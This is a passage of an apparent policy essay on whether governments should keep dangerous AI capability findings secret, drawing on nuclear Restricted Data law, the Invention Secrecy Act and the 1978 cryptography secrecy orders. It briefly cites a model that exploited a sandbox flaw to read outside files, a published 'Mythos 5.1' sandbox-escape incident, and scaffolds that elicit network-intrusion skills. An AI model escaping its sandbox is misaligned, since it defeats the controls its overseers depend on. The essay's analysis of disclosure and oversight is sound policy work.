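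But they also doubt whether restricting information is the right tool. If the average person can use a model that reconstructs nuclear secrets, they suggest, policy should perhaps focus more on "downstream interventions". This is persuasive for bomb designs. A design is of little use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and governments can guard those materials whether or not the design is public. The argument is weaker for a discovery like SILEX, because a new enrichment method could make the material easier to get. If a model ever produces such a method, keeping it secret would matter more than keeping secret a bomb design that several governments worked out long ago.

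### Testing models for nuclear knowledge

A developer cannot fully test for these dangers on its own, because a tester has to know the correct answer to a weapons question to judge the model's answer, and the correct answer may be Restricted Data. The questions can also be sensitive, because the details a weapons scientist asks about are likely to be the ones that matter. The natural tester is therefore the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

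Anthropic has worked with the NNSA since 2024. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, the company said that it relied on the NNSA for nuclear evaluations and ran none internally. The agency gave it only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic did not publish the results. The NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear power or medicine, and the company used the list to build an automatic filter.

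The Act limits what public system cards, including those developers issued in 2026, can report about such tests. They cannot include a correct weapon design, the details of a critical production step, test questions that reveal secret weapons knowledge, or an elicitation method that contains such knowledge.

Scores are less straightforward, because what they reveal depends on whether the questions are public. If a card reported that a model had answered 60% of the questions correctly and the questions stayed secret, readers would learn nothing about how to build a weapon. If the questions were public, readers could use the same score to judge how far to trust the model's answers, and with a mark for each question they would know which answers were right. The rule against confirming Restricted Data that appears in the press exists for a similar reason. An uncleared person may have several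 plausible designs and no way to choose between them, so a cleared tester who identifies the correct one gives away the secret.

The definition of Restricted Data does not appear to forbid a company from reporting merely that the NNSA tested its model or that the company then added safeguards, because those facts concern the model rather than the weapon. A contract with the NNSA might forbid it, however, and an official could classify the government's own results under the executive order that governs ordinary classification.

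Readers therefore learn much less from a system card about nuclear risks than about cyber risks. Anthropic could describe what Mythos Preview did to operating systems and browsers, and outside researchers could run their own cyber tests on rival models. Those researchers cannot run similar nuclear weapons tests without clearances and the correct answers to check a model's output against. If a card reports only that the NNSA has tested a model and that the remaining risk is low, a rival developer cannot tell whether the model contained little information about nuclear weapons or contained a great deal that a good filter blocked. In the second case, the rival would have good reason to test its own model before releasing it.

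## Proposals for a Restricted Data law covering AI

If a company discovers in its own tests that its model can design a pathogen or shut down a power grid, neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the executive order on classification makes the finding secret. Congress could create a new category for such findings, modelled on Restricted Data, that would bind companies, universities and anyone else who made them independently.

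### Who has suggested it

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the idea in detail. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Under the scheme they describe, Congress would let certain agencies classify AI research, including research done entirely outside government, and researchers could publish only what the government had declassified. They pair this with a licensing system for releasing models. They call both policies "sound" but do not argue for giving either priority, and most of the paper is about whether the policies would survive in court.

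Mark and Scher are mainly worried about discoveries that help people build more powerful models. They compare computer chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. A capability finding instead reports what an existing model can do. Elicitation methods belong in both groups, because tools that bring out a dangerous skill also make the model more capable.

The best-known version of the idea is an anecdote from Marc Andreessen, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. The two had meetings with White House staff in May 2024. After that year's election, Andreessen described the meetings to the journalist Bari Weiss in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He said officials had told them the government took whole branches of physics out of open research during the Cold War and could do the same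 to the mathematics behind AI. Mind Matters quotes a January 2025 retelling in which the officials' reply began "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War".

In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026), Horowitz recalled arguing that AI is mathematics, so regulating models would mean outlawing mathematics. The official answered "Yes, we can do that" and pointed to nuclear physics in the 1940s. This is more modest than Andreessen's version and easier to believe, because the government did classify much of nuclear physics in that decade. Horowitz wondered whether secrecy had also held back fundamental physics since then, but said he did not know what was still classified.

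Nobody in these accounts names the official, and the published denials address a different claim by Andreessen, that the Biden administration wanted only two or three AI companies to survive. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, disputed that claim in an interview with Klein (2025), *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, and said he had met Andreessen once. Klein did not ask him about classified mathematics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the same claim with "Never anything like that", according to TechCrunch. In March 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, reposted Andreessen's account with the comment "True" (MRC Free Speech America, 2026), but this adds little evidence because Sacks had not worked in the Biden White House.

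Even if both investors remember correctly, an official who says that the government *could* classify something has not announced a plan to do so. The administration's published record suggests that it had no such plan. Buchanan noted that a government report in about July 2024, about two months after the meeting, found no evidence yet to justify restricting open-weight models. An administration about to classify the mathematics of AI would probably not have let companies keep publishing whole models.

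Other writers want to borrow different parts of nuclear law. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), by Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, praises the 1954 Act for opening nuclear technology to private business under a single federal regulator. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would copy the Energy Department's hazard categories. Under this proposal, federal agencies would set danger levels for AI models, specify the safeguards required at each level, and publish the levels within six months.

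### What the law would have to define

The Atomic Energy Act can define its subject matter fairly briefly because it concerns particular weapons and materials. An AI law has no comparably specific subject. The same model and prompt may find a software flaw for someone who wants to fix it and for someone who wants to exploit it. Congress could list forbidden techniques, but the list would soon be out of date. It could name dangerous capabilities, but that would cover a great deal of ordinary testing. Or it could set a level of harm, but then someone would have to predict how much harm each finding might do.

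The law would also have to specify who decides which findings are restricted. The Energy Department employs weapons scientists who can recognise a weapons secret, but expertise on dangerous AI is spread across several agencies. CAISI tests models, but it belongs to NIST, which sets standards and cannot enforce them. The NSA has expertise in cyberattacks, but it also collects foreign intelligence and may prefer some flaws to stay unfixed. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, responds to reports that the NSA is considering restrictions on the use of AI in cryptography research. He argues that stopping researchers from finding weaknesses could leave businesses, consumers and the government itself more exposed. His objection is particularly strong if the agency that imposes secrecy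 could also exploit the weakness.

The law would also have to specify whether dangerous findings become secret automatically or only when an official decides they should. Suppose an engineer at a start-up runs a routine test and the model produces workable instructions for making a virus more contagious. If such results are automatically secret, she holds information she has no clearance to see, and she might break the law by telling her company's safety team. If secrecy begins only when a senior official signs an order, as the Energy Department's rule for private discoveries requires, she can post the instructions online before any official has heard of them. A compromise would be to make findings secret automatically for a short period, perhaps 30 days. During that time the finder could tell the company's safety staff and one named agency, and the secrecy would then lapse unless an official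 extended it.

Restricted Data has no expiry date, which would be a mistake for most AI findings because open-weight models catch up quickly. A sensible law would end secrecy on a fixed date unless an official gave new reasons for it, and earlier if a freely available model could do the same thing. It would also let the finder challenge the secrecy in court. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that courts expect of licensing schemes for speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Congress could write the same safeguards into a secrecy law.

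### Two definitions, tested

A narrow definition might read:

*Restricted AI Data means prompts, software or training instructions that tests have shown to make an existing AI model give a non-expert substantial help in causing at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.*

A broad definition might read:

*Restricted AI Data means any information showing that an AI model can cause, or help a person to cause, serious harm to public safety or national security.*

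| Finding | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| A model completes a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts | Public, though the tools used in the test might be secret | Secret |
| Non-experts using a model have 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus | Public, though the prompts they used might be secret | Secret |
| A model exploits a flaw in its sandbox and reads files outside | Public | Secret if an official considers the harm serious |

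The narrow definition would not classify the cyber score, because nobody can attack a network with a score. The broad definition would have barred Anthropic from publishing what Mythos Preview could do to operating systems and browsers, which was the main public warning that software companies and their customers had. It would also apply to models that anyone can download, so a student who ran GLM-5.3 on a public test and posted a high score would be disclosing classified information.

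The biology result shows a subtler problem with the broad definition. The finding that a model helped non-experts write protocols would be secret, while the laboratory study that found no significant benefit from models' help would stay public because it showed no dangerous capability. Readers would see only the reassuring evidence and would reasonably conclude that the risk was lower than it was. The two studies also cause trouble for the narrow definition, because officials might disagree about whether the prompts gave "substantial help" depending on which study they relied on.

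The sandbox escape resembles the Mythos 5.1 incident that Anthropic published. Secrecy seems hardest to justify for this type of finding, because an attacker would learn little from it but other developers could use it to check their own sandboxes. Under the broad definition, an official could still suppress it, and a developer embarrassed by a failure of its controls might welcome that.

The narrow definition is clearly better, but it still has problems. It omits harmful outputs, so it would make the prompts that produced a pathogen design secret but not the design itself, which Congress would need a second clause to cover. It might also cover ordinary engineering, since scaffolds that make models better at software engineering could presumably help an attacker too. The law should not make every good programming tool a secret. Unlike a bomb design, a method could also change status as new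 models are released. A set of prompts that achieved nothing in January might work on a model released in June, and become secret only after hundreds of people had read it.

### Secrecy as a prior restraint

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including scientific speech. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. An administrative restraint is a licensing scheme that allows speech once the speaker has met certain conditions. A classic restraint forbids the speech outright, and they include secrecy for privately made research in this group. Classifying such research forbids private researchers to share their own findings, whereas classifying government documents mainly restricts the government's own staff and contractors.

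Classifying AI research does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it. In 1971 the *New York Times* began printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The government had to ask the courts to stop the newspaper, and the Supreme Court refused. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher treat these words as the test that an AI secrecy law would have to pass.

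Working code that exploits an unfixed flaw in hospital software might pass the test, because an attacker could use it the same day and patients could die. The prompts behind a biology result are a harder case, because the damage could be irreparable but would not be immediate if the attacker still had to obtain materials and do months of laboratory work. A score would almost certainly fail, since it does no damage directly. The test therefore fits the narrow definition much better than the broad one.

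Mark and Scher expect judges to demand hard evidence. The trial judge who blocked the hydrogen bomb article in the *Progressive* case knew what a hydrogen bomb does, but in 2025 Mark and Scher had no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI to cite. The evidence about cyberattacks has become considerably stronger since then, because testers have watched models complete whole attacks in simulations. But judges might still not accept evidence that a model can do damage as proof that a publication surely will.

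Congress could avoid some of this difficulty by punishing publication afterwards instead of seeking orders to block it in advance. A criminal law aimed at a particular subject would still have to pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling government interest and restrict little more speech than necessary. The government has sometimes met this standard in security cases. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack.

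Prosecution, however, comes too late to keep a method off the internet, and a trial may reveal more secrets than the original leak did. Mark and Scher say officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline for this reason. When prosecutors do act, they tend to use the espionage laws rather than the Atomic Energy Act. They did so in 2008 against Ben-Ami Kadish, who had passed an Israeli agent about 150 documents, some of which contained Restricted Data.

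### Universities, companies and code

American courts have long protected academic freedom, and Mark and Scher are confident that the First Amendment covers AI research in universities. They think it probably covers company research too, but say judges might treat that research as a less protected form of speech. If so, the government would find it easier to silence the developers, who make most of the important findings, than a professor who repeated their tests.

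This distinction may help the government less than it appears to. Courts have mostly applied the category of commercial speech to advertising. A system card has some promotional value, but a long technical account of how a model might help someone build a weapon is not an ordinary advertisement. Customers and other developers also have an interest in reading it, and Mark and Scher point out that the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers.

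Software raises a further difficulty because code both expresses ideas and makes machines do things. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated it as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish it. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal trial court in California agreed that his source code was speech. The appeals court's reasoning covered only source code, which programmers read, and not object code, which only instructs a machine. The case ended without creating a binding precedent.

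Mark and Scher infer from *Bernstein v. Department of State* that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers discuss, but not model weights, which nobody can read. An elicitation method could fall into either category. A paper explaining why a prompt works is addressed to people. A script that automatically sends a model 10,000 prompts is closer to object code, even if each prompt is in plain English. Later courts have often upheld restrictions on code because of what it does, including code that helps people make untraceable guns. The government therefore has a better chance of restricting a ready-made attack tool than an article describing one.

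### Why Congress would have to act first

A president cannot simply order agencies to classify private AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher are certain that regulating AI is such a question, noting that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of the law that gives it power.

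Existing statutes give the government little power to restrict the publication of AI findings. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry to meet defence needs. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it. But Mark and Scher read the Act as a tool for increasing the supply of materials the military needs. On their reading, officials might use it to make companies report large training runs, but not to stop them publishing.

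Even with a new statute, an agency might issue rules too slowly. Before an important rule takes effect, the White House budget office can spend up to 90 days on the draft. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days on the final version. These steps alone could last seven or eight months, longer than open-weight models have recently lagged behind leading models in cyber capabilities. By Mark and Scher's count, approval for collecting information from companies could take a further 208 days. They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this process. Exemptions already exist for emergencies and for military and foreign affairs matters, and a secrecy law might qualify.

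The delay would affect general rules more than decisions about single findings. An agency could apply a definition based on harm to a new model in days, but it would have to amend a list of forbidden techniques repeatedly. This is another reason to define the subject by harm, even though harm is hard to predict.

### Contracts and voluntary agreements

The government can avoid most of these problems if a developer agrees to keep its findings secret. A company that signs a nondisclosure agreement limits its own speech, and courts readily enforce such agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that required Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to submit his writing for review. He had published a book without doing so, and the government took the profits without having to show that the book had done immediate or irreparable damage.

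An agreement also needs no new statute and no definition that fits the whole industry. A developer and CAISI could agree, for example, that the developer may publish its scores but not the prompts. If government testers produce the results, an official can classify them under the existing executive order.

A contract binds only those who sign it, so a competitor or a student who discovers the same method can publish it. The main advantage of a born-secret law over contracts is that it would bind them too, at least inside the United States.

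It also matters whether a developer is really free to refuse. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* puts quotation marks around "voluntary" when describing the government's early access to models under the June 2026 order. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) called the administration's arrangements a de facto licensing system and noted that the administration had not published the framework behind them. If a developer had to accept secrecy in order to release its products, a judge might decide that its consent was not voluntary and apply the rules on prior restraint.

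### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Supporters of an AI version of Restricted Data can point to some success with the original. Mark and Scher observe that no country has used nuclear weapons in combat since 1945, that nine states have them, and that there are no widely publicised reports of any other group obtaining one. Horowitz draws the opposite conclusion, because Soviet spies obtained the American design, including its trigger mechanism, despite the secrecy. Neither observation settles the question, since secrecy can fail against a determined superpower and still slow down everybody else, and terrorists may lack nuclear weapons mainly because they cannot get plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

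The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that nuclear weapons require scarce materials. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs fissile material, while using an elicitation method may take only a downloaded model and rented computers. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox were cheap once the researchers had developed their method.

Defenders of secrecy reply that chips are also scarce, since only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. This is a good argument for protecting knowledge about building such models, but not for protecting methods that work on models already in circulation. Defenders also reply that controlling information matters more when there is no material barrier. Mark and Scher accept that the barriers to AI development are much lower than those to nuclear weapons, and conclude that the government would find it extremely difficult,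 if not impossible, to monitor AI secrecy without a strong classification scheme. They are right that the need is greater, but the low barriers also let more people rediscover the secret, which a classification scheme cannot prevent.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns the technology. The government built the first bombs in its own laboratories and could choose who worked there. Buchanan described AI to Klein as the first revolutionary technology in about a century that the Defense Department had not funded, which left the government with less understanding of it and less power to shape it. He also worried about security at the companies, saying that people at "the right San Francisco house party" don't share the model but do talk to some degree about their techniques. Researchers also change employers often and take what they know with them.

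A 2025 War on the Rocks article describes the leading AI developers as "more like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" than ordinary companies, and argues that the government should aim to prevent foreign theft rather than catch spies afterwards. Private ownership would not rule out a Restricted Data law for AI, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies use nuclear secrets under permits and clearances. A handful of American developers could probably learn to work under similar rules. The rules would be much harder to apply to thousands of smaller companies and university groups that test models made by others, and American law could not bind Chinese developers.

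Nuclear secrets are also easier to recognise. A physicist can usually tell that a detailed bomb design or a critical step in enriching uranium is sensitive, whoever holds it. The danger of an AI finding depends on which models people can get, what safeguards those models have, and how much the user already knows. Defenders of such a law can answer that testers already judge these factors when they decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and that officials could use the same thresholds to decide what is secret. This would work reasonably well for a few severe cases. But developers can follow a threshold only if they know where it is, which is why *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would publish its hazard levels.

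## Secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act

Congress has not passed a secrecy law for AI, but the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already lets the government order a private patent applicant to keep an invention secret, even if the applicant has no government contract and the invention is not nuclear. The United States used secrecy orders in both world wars. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), Congress made the system permanent shortly before a peace treaty with Japan that would have ended the wartime orders and made the secret applications public.

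The Act matters for AI because an elicitation method can be an invention. Suppose a California start-up builds a scaffold that gets ordinary language models to break into company networks. It wants to sell the scaffold to firms that test their own defences, and it applies for a patent to stop competitors from copying it.

### From application to order

A patent application must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it, so the start-up's filing would contain the whole method. The Patent and Trademark Office screens every application. USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, in the office's manual, applies the rules even to provisional applications, the simpler filings inventors use to secure an early filing date. In October 2025 the patent examiners' union told a court that 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do the screening and spend little more than two minutes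 on each application, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The union had a reason to understate the work, because it was contesting an order that treated the office as a national security agency.

The examiners work from a list of sensitive technologies. The 1971 edition is public and ranges from chemical warfare agents to inflatable boats. Nestor found that the government has released the 2009 edition with everything except the broad headings blacked out. "Computers" is a heading in both editions, but an applicant cannot tell whether it covers AI scaffolds. An examiner with two minutes would probably notice a title such as "autonomous network intrusion", but could easily miss the same method described as a way of splitting long tasks into steps.

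Section 181 of the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires the patent office to show a patent application to the defence agencies if disclosure might harm national security. These include the Defense Department, the Energy Department and any other agency the President has designated. Everyone who reads the application signs a dated acknowledgement. The agency decides whether to ask for a secrecy order, and the office must issue one if asked.

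The standard depends on who owns the invention. If the government has a property interest, for instance because it paid for the work, an agency need only believe that disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security. For a purely private invention like the start-up's, it must conclude that disclosure "would" be. Section 181 does not define "detrimental", but the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long tracked these orders, points out that it is a lower standard than the "damage" required to classify a document.

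USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest mainly prevents unlawful export and allows ordinary business use. Another requires the applicant to treat the technical data like any other classified material. The third, a general order, covers cases that fit neither of the other two.

Under section 181, an order lasts up to a year, and the patent office must renew it if the defence agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. The section does not limit the number of renewals. An order in force during a war or a declared national emergency can last until some months after the war or emergency ends. The applicant can petition the office to lift the order, and the office forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. The applicant can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. USPTO's *Examination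 of Secrecy Order Cases* explains that examiners with security clearance meanwhile continue to assess the application in a secure location, stopping just before they would grant the patent.

### Permits, foreign filing and penalties

The start-up might need to show its scaffold to an investor, or to warn a model developer whose safeguards the scaffold defeats. Section 182 allows disclosure if the Patent Office consents, which requires the agreement of every agency that requested the order. Under 37 CFR 5.5, the implementing regulation, the petitioner must give the full reason for the disclosure and explain any clearance the recipient is known to hold. The USPTO expects only about 20 petitions a year for permits or changes to an order, and five to lift an order.

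Under section 184, anyone who makes an invention in the United States must either obtain a licence or wait six months after filing at home before filing abroad. If the invention is under a secrecy order, the agencies must agree to the licence. Section 185 denies an American patent to people who file abroad without permission, but they can ask for a retroactive licence if they made an honest mistake. These limits depend on where the work took place, so they would not apply to a method invented entirely at a London laboratory, though Britain has its own restrictions.

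Under section 182, an applicant who discloses the invention in breach of an order may lose the patent and any claim for compensation. Section 186 adds a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. According to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, the criminal penalty applies to people who know of the order and wilfully disclose the invention or material information about it. A rival that independently built the same scaffold without knowing of the order could publish it. Section 187 exempts officials acting within their authority, and section 188 lets agencies make rules and delegate their powers.

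### Compensation

Section 183 entitles the applicant to compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the applicant and the agency cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers just, and the applicant can sue for the rest. But the applicant can claim compensation for damage only after the patent office has said that it would grant the patent if not for the order.

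Few inventors recover much compensation. To prove a loss, they usually need evidence from customers or investors, whom the order forbids them to approach. Sierra IP Law cites James Constant's case, in which a court accepted that lost financing and licensing could count as damage. After a trial, he still received nothing because the judges found his evidence speculative. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000, the Federation of American Scientists reports. They had also argued that the Act violated the First Amendment, but the court dismissed that claim because the government had already lifted the orders.

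The start-up would probably fare worse than the Damnjanovics, because patent examination commonly takes years and better models might make its scaffold worthless before it could claim compensation.

### How many orders there are

The figures up to fiscal 2024 (fiscal years end on 30 September) come from the Patent Office, through the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* and the group's earlier reports. For 2025, *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, gives the number of orders in force and the number imposed on private inventors. The other two 2025 figures come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (bikepaths, 2024), an unsigned web page that has evidently been updated since. It is a weak source, but its figures account exactly for the rise from 6,471 to 6,543.

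| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New orders | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

Private inventors received about half of the new orders in 2018 and 18% in 2025. Most of the others covered work that the government did or funded. The jump in 2024 came mainly from the Navy and the Air Force, and orders to private inventors did not increase.

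Secrecy orders tend to stay in force. In fiscal 2025 the government lifted fewer than one in 200 of the orders in force at the start of the year. Lasting secrecy may suit a missile component, but it may suit findings about AI cyber capabilities less well, because open-weight models have recently matched leading models' cyber skills within months.

The counts are not broken down by technology, so it is unclear from them whether any order covers an AI invention, and no example seems to be public. The Act can apply to software. In 1991, private inventors received 506 of the 774 new orders, in fields that included software and semiconductors.

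### What an order could cover

Patents protect inventions such as processes, machines and new substances. A model's ability to break into hospital networks is a fact about the model, and facts cannot be patented. The Act therefore does not cover most of what a developer learns from its tests.

| What the developer has | Could an order cover it? |
|---|---|
| A new elicitation method, such as a scaffold | Yes, if the developer applies for a patent |
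| A new training method | Yes, if the developer applies |
| A new testing method, such as a system that builds simulated networks and grades attacks on them | Yes, if the developer applies |
| A toxic molecule designed with a model's help | Possibly, if a person counts as its inventor and the developer applies |
| Code that exploits one software flaw | In theory, but hardly anyone would seek a patent on it |
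| The bare fact or a score | Not by itself |
| A risk report | No, unless it describes an invention under an order |
| A method kept as a trade secret | No |

A secrecy order could indirectly cover a score. If the start-up's application reported that the scaffold raised a model's success rate from 20% to 70%, those figures might be "material information" about the invention, and publishing them might be a crime. The start-up could avoid this risk by leaving the results out of the application, as long as it still explained how the scaffold worked.

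An agency can request a secrecy order before the patent office decides whether an invention is patentable, so even an application with no chance of approval can expose the applicant to one. This matters for software because courts often refuse patents on it as an abstract idea, and the office changed how it judges eligibility in 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *A Seismic Shift at the USPTO* (2025).

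Publishing first is the easiest way around the Act. American law lets inventors apply for a patent up to a year after disclosing an invention. Nestor argues that reforms in force since 2013 weakened the Act by extending this grace period to more disclosures abroad. The start-up could post its scaffold online in January and apply in June, when a secrecy order would be almost pointless. The company would lose patent rights in many other countries, which have stricter rules on earlier publication, but it might accept that if it mainly wanted American customers.

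The Act also adds limited secrecy, because the Patent Office normally keeps an application confidential for 18 months anyway, and by then an elicitation method for this year's models may be of little interest. An order issued soon after filing mainly stops the inventor from selling or publishing the method during those 18 months.

### Would developers stop filing?

For an ordinary AI company, an order is too unlikely to affect the decision. Squires (2026), the Patent Office's director, told a congressional committee that the office had received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025. Private inventors received 18 orders, or roughly one for every 26,000 applications. The odds must be much higher for somebody who files a method of breaking into networks, and that applicant also has more to lose.

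Such a company can keep its method as a trade secret, since customers never need to see a scaffold that runs on the company's own servers. Patents carry another risk even without a secrecy order, because foreign governments read them. Keller (2026), in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, calls patent filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database. Developers of dangerous methods therefore already have good reasons not to file, and secrecy orders probably add little to those reasons.

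The best evidence that secrecy orders can change behaviour comes from the Second World War, when the patent office issued more than 11,000. The economist Daniel Gross found that affected firms shifted their patenting away from the fields concerned, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. He also found that secrecy hindered later research. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, which had generally stayed secret for longer.

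If AI developers reacted in the same way, the government would get some of the secrecy it wanted, since trade secrets are not public. But it would lose its early look at the method. An agency that receives an application from the Patent Office can work out how to defend against the invention, whereas developers do not have to show it their trade secrets.

### The cryptography orders of 1978

Officials have already tried to use the Act against a fast-moving civilian technology. In the mid-1970s the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the government, was losing its near-monopoly on advanced cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. A team at MIT soon produced a practical version. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned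 a professional society that its members' papers and conferences might break arms export rules.

That October, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a data encryption device. A federal science agency had helped fund his research. The same month, Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, and three partners applied for a patent on the Phasorphone, which scrambled voices on telephones and citizens' band radio. They hoped to sell it cheaply to the public. In April 1978, both applications received secrecy orders at the NSA's request.

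Both men went public. Werner Baum, the chancellor of Davida's university, protested to officials and the press that the government had silenced a professor without a hearing. The government withdrew Davida's order in June. Nicolai and his partners, who had no university to support them, took their case to the newspapers, and the government withdrew their order in October. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later blamed Davida's order on a bureaucratic error and said Nicolai's had been an attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed.

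Nestor quotes the director as saying in 1979 that if the inventor had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". The same information could be treated as dangerous in a patent application but be legal to publish in a journal, so the orders penalised inventors who wanted a patent and missed the academics who were advancing the field.

Inman wanted something like the Energy Department's authority over nuclear research. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a group of cryptographers, mathematicians and administrators to talk with the NSA about the problem. Baum was one of the group's leaders and Davida was a member. In 1981 the group rejected compulsory controls and recommended voluntary review. Davida dissented because he opposed any restraint on research outside government.

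Under the scheme, researchers could send the NSA a paper before publication. If the agency objected to a passage, it would explain why, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a small committee. The President's science adviser would choose most of its members from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only advise, and authors remained free to publish.

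Researchers sent in papers, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. But the scheme depended on everyone's cooperation. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle describing new encryption methods. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. A reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

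The voluntary scheme did not end secrecy orders on cryptography. In early 1987 the Army obtained one covering a method that three Israeli researchers, including Adi Shamir, had developed for proving one's identity without revealing a password. They had already described it at conferences in several countries, and the government withdrew the order within days.

### Voluntary review of AI findings

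A similar scheme for AI could cover far more than the Act does, because developers could submit risk reports and unpatented elicitation methods as well as inventions. CAISI would be a natural reviewer because, unlike the NSA, it has no codebreaking work to protect. However, other agencies would have to advise it on weapons and cyberattacks.

Compromise should also be easier in AI than in cryptography, where removing the algorithm from a paper leaves little to publish. An AI developer can usually remove the prompts, test questions and harmful output and still warn people what its model can do.

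The Merkle case suggests that some companies might not feel free to refuse requests under such a voluntary scheme. Xerox had government business to protect, and so do many AI developers. A company that hoped to sell models to the Pentagon, or wanted quick approval for its next release, might treat every suggestion from a reviewer as an order. A university researcher would have less to fear from refusing, and a developer in China would have no reason to take part.

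The reviewer would also have to be quick. Someone who has found a way round a popular model's safeguards may need to warn its developer within days, so the scheme should let researchers send that warning without waiting for the reviewer's reply. For wider publication, a limit of perhaps 30 days would give officials time to object to a prompt or a test question without delaying the public warning for long. Davida and Nicolai waited about six months just to learn that the government objected, and a delay that long could use up most of the time defenders have before attackers get a comparable open-weight model.

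## The classified tests of frontier models begun in 2026

The review scheme that the government set up in 2026 is voluntary, like the NSA's old arrangement for reviewing cryptographers' papers, and the NSA again has a leading role. The new scheme reviews AI models, and the test is classified. The government needed no new statute for this, because officials can already classify what government testers produce.

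### What an official may classify

The National Archives office that oversees classification told agencies on 30 March that Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, governs how they handle classified information on AI systems (ISOO, 2026). The order lets officials classify only information in one of its eight categories, but government findings about AI could fall into any of them.

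| Category in the order | A government finding that could fall into it |
|---|---|
| Military plans, weapons systems or operations | How well a model plans an air campaign |
| Foreign government information | A test result that Britain shares in confidence |
| Intelligence activities, sources or methods, and cryptology | A model's success at breaking a cipher |
| Foreign relations or foreign activities of the United States | A comparison of American and Chinese models prepared for diplomatic talks |
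| Scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security | A score on a cyber benchmark |
| Government programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials or facilities | A flaw that a model finds in the alarms at a plutonium store |
| Vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, infrastructure and the like relating to national security | The flaws that Mythos found in classified networks |
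| Development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction | A laboratory study of whether a model helps novices grow a virus |

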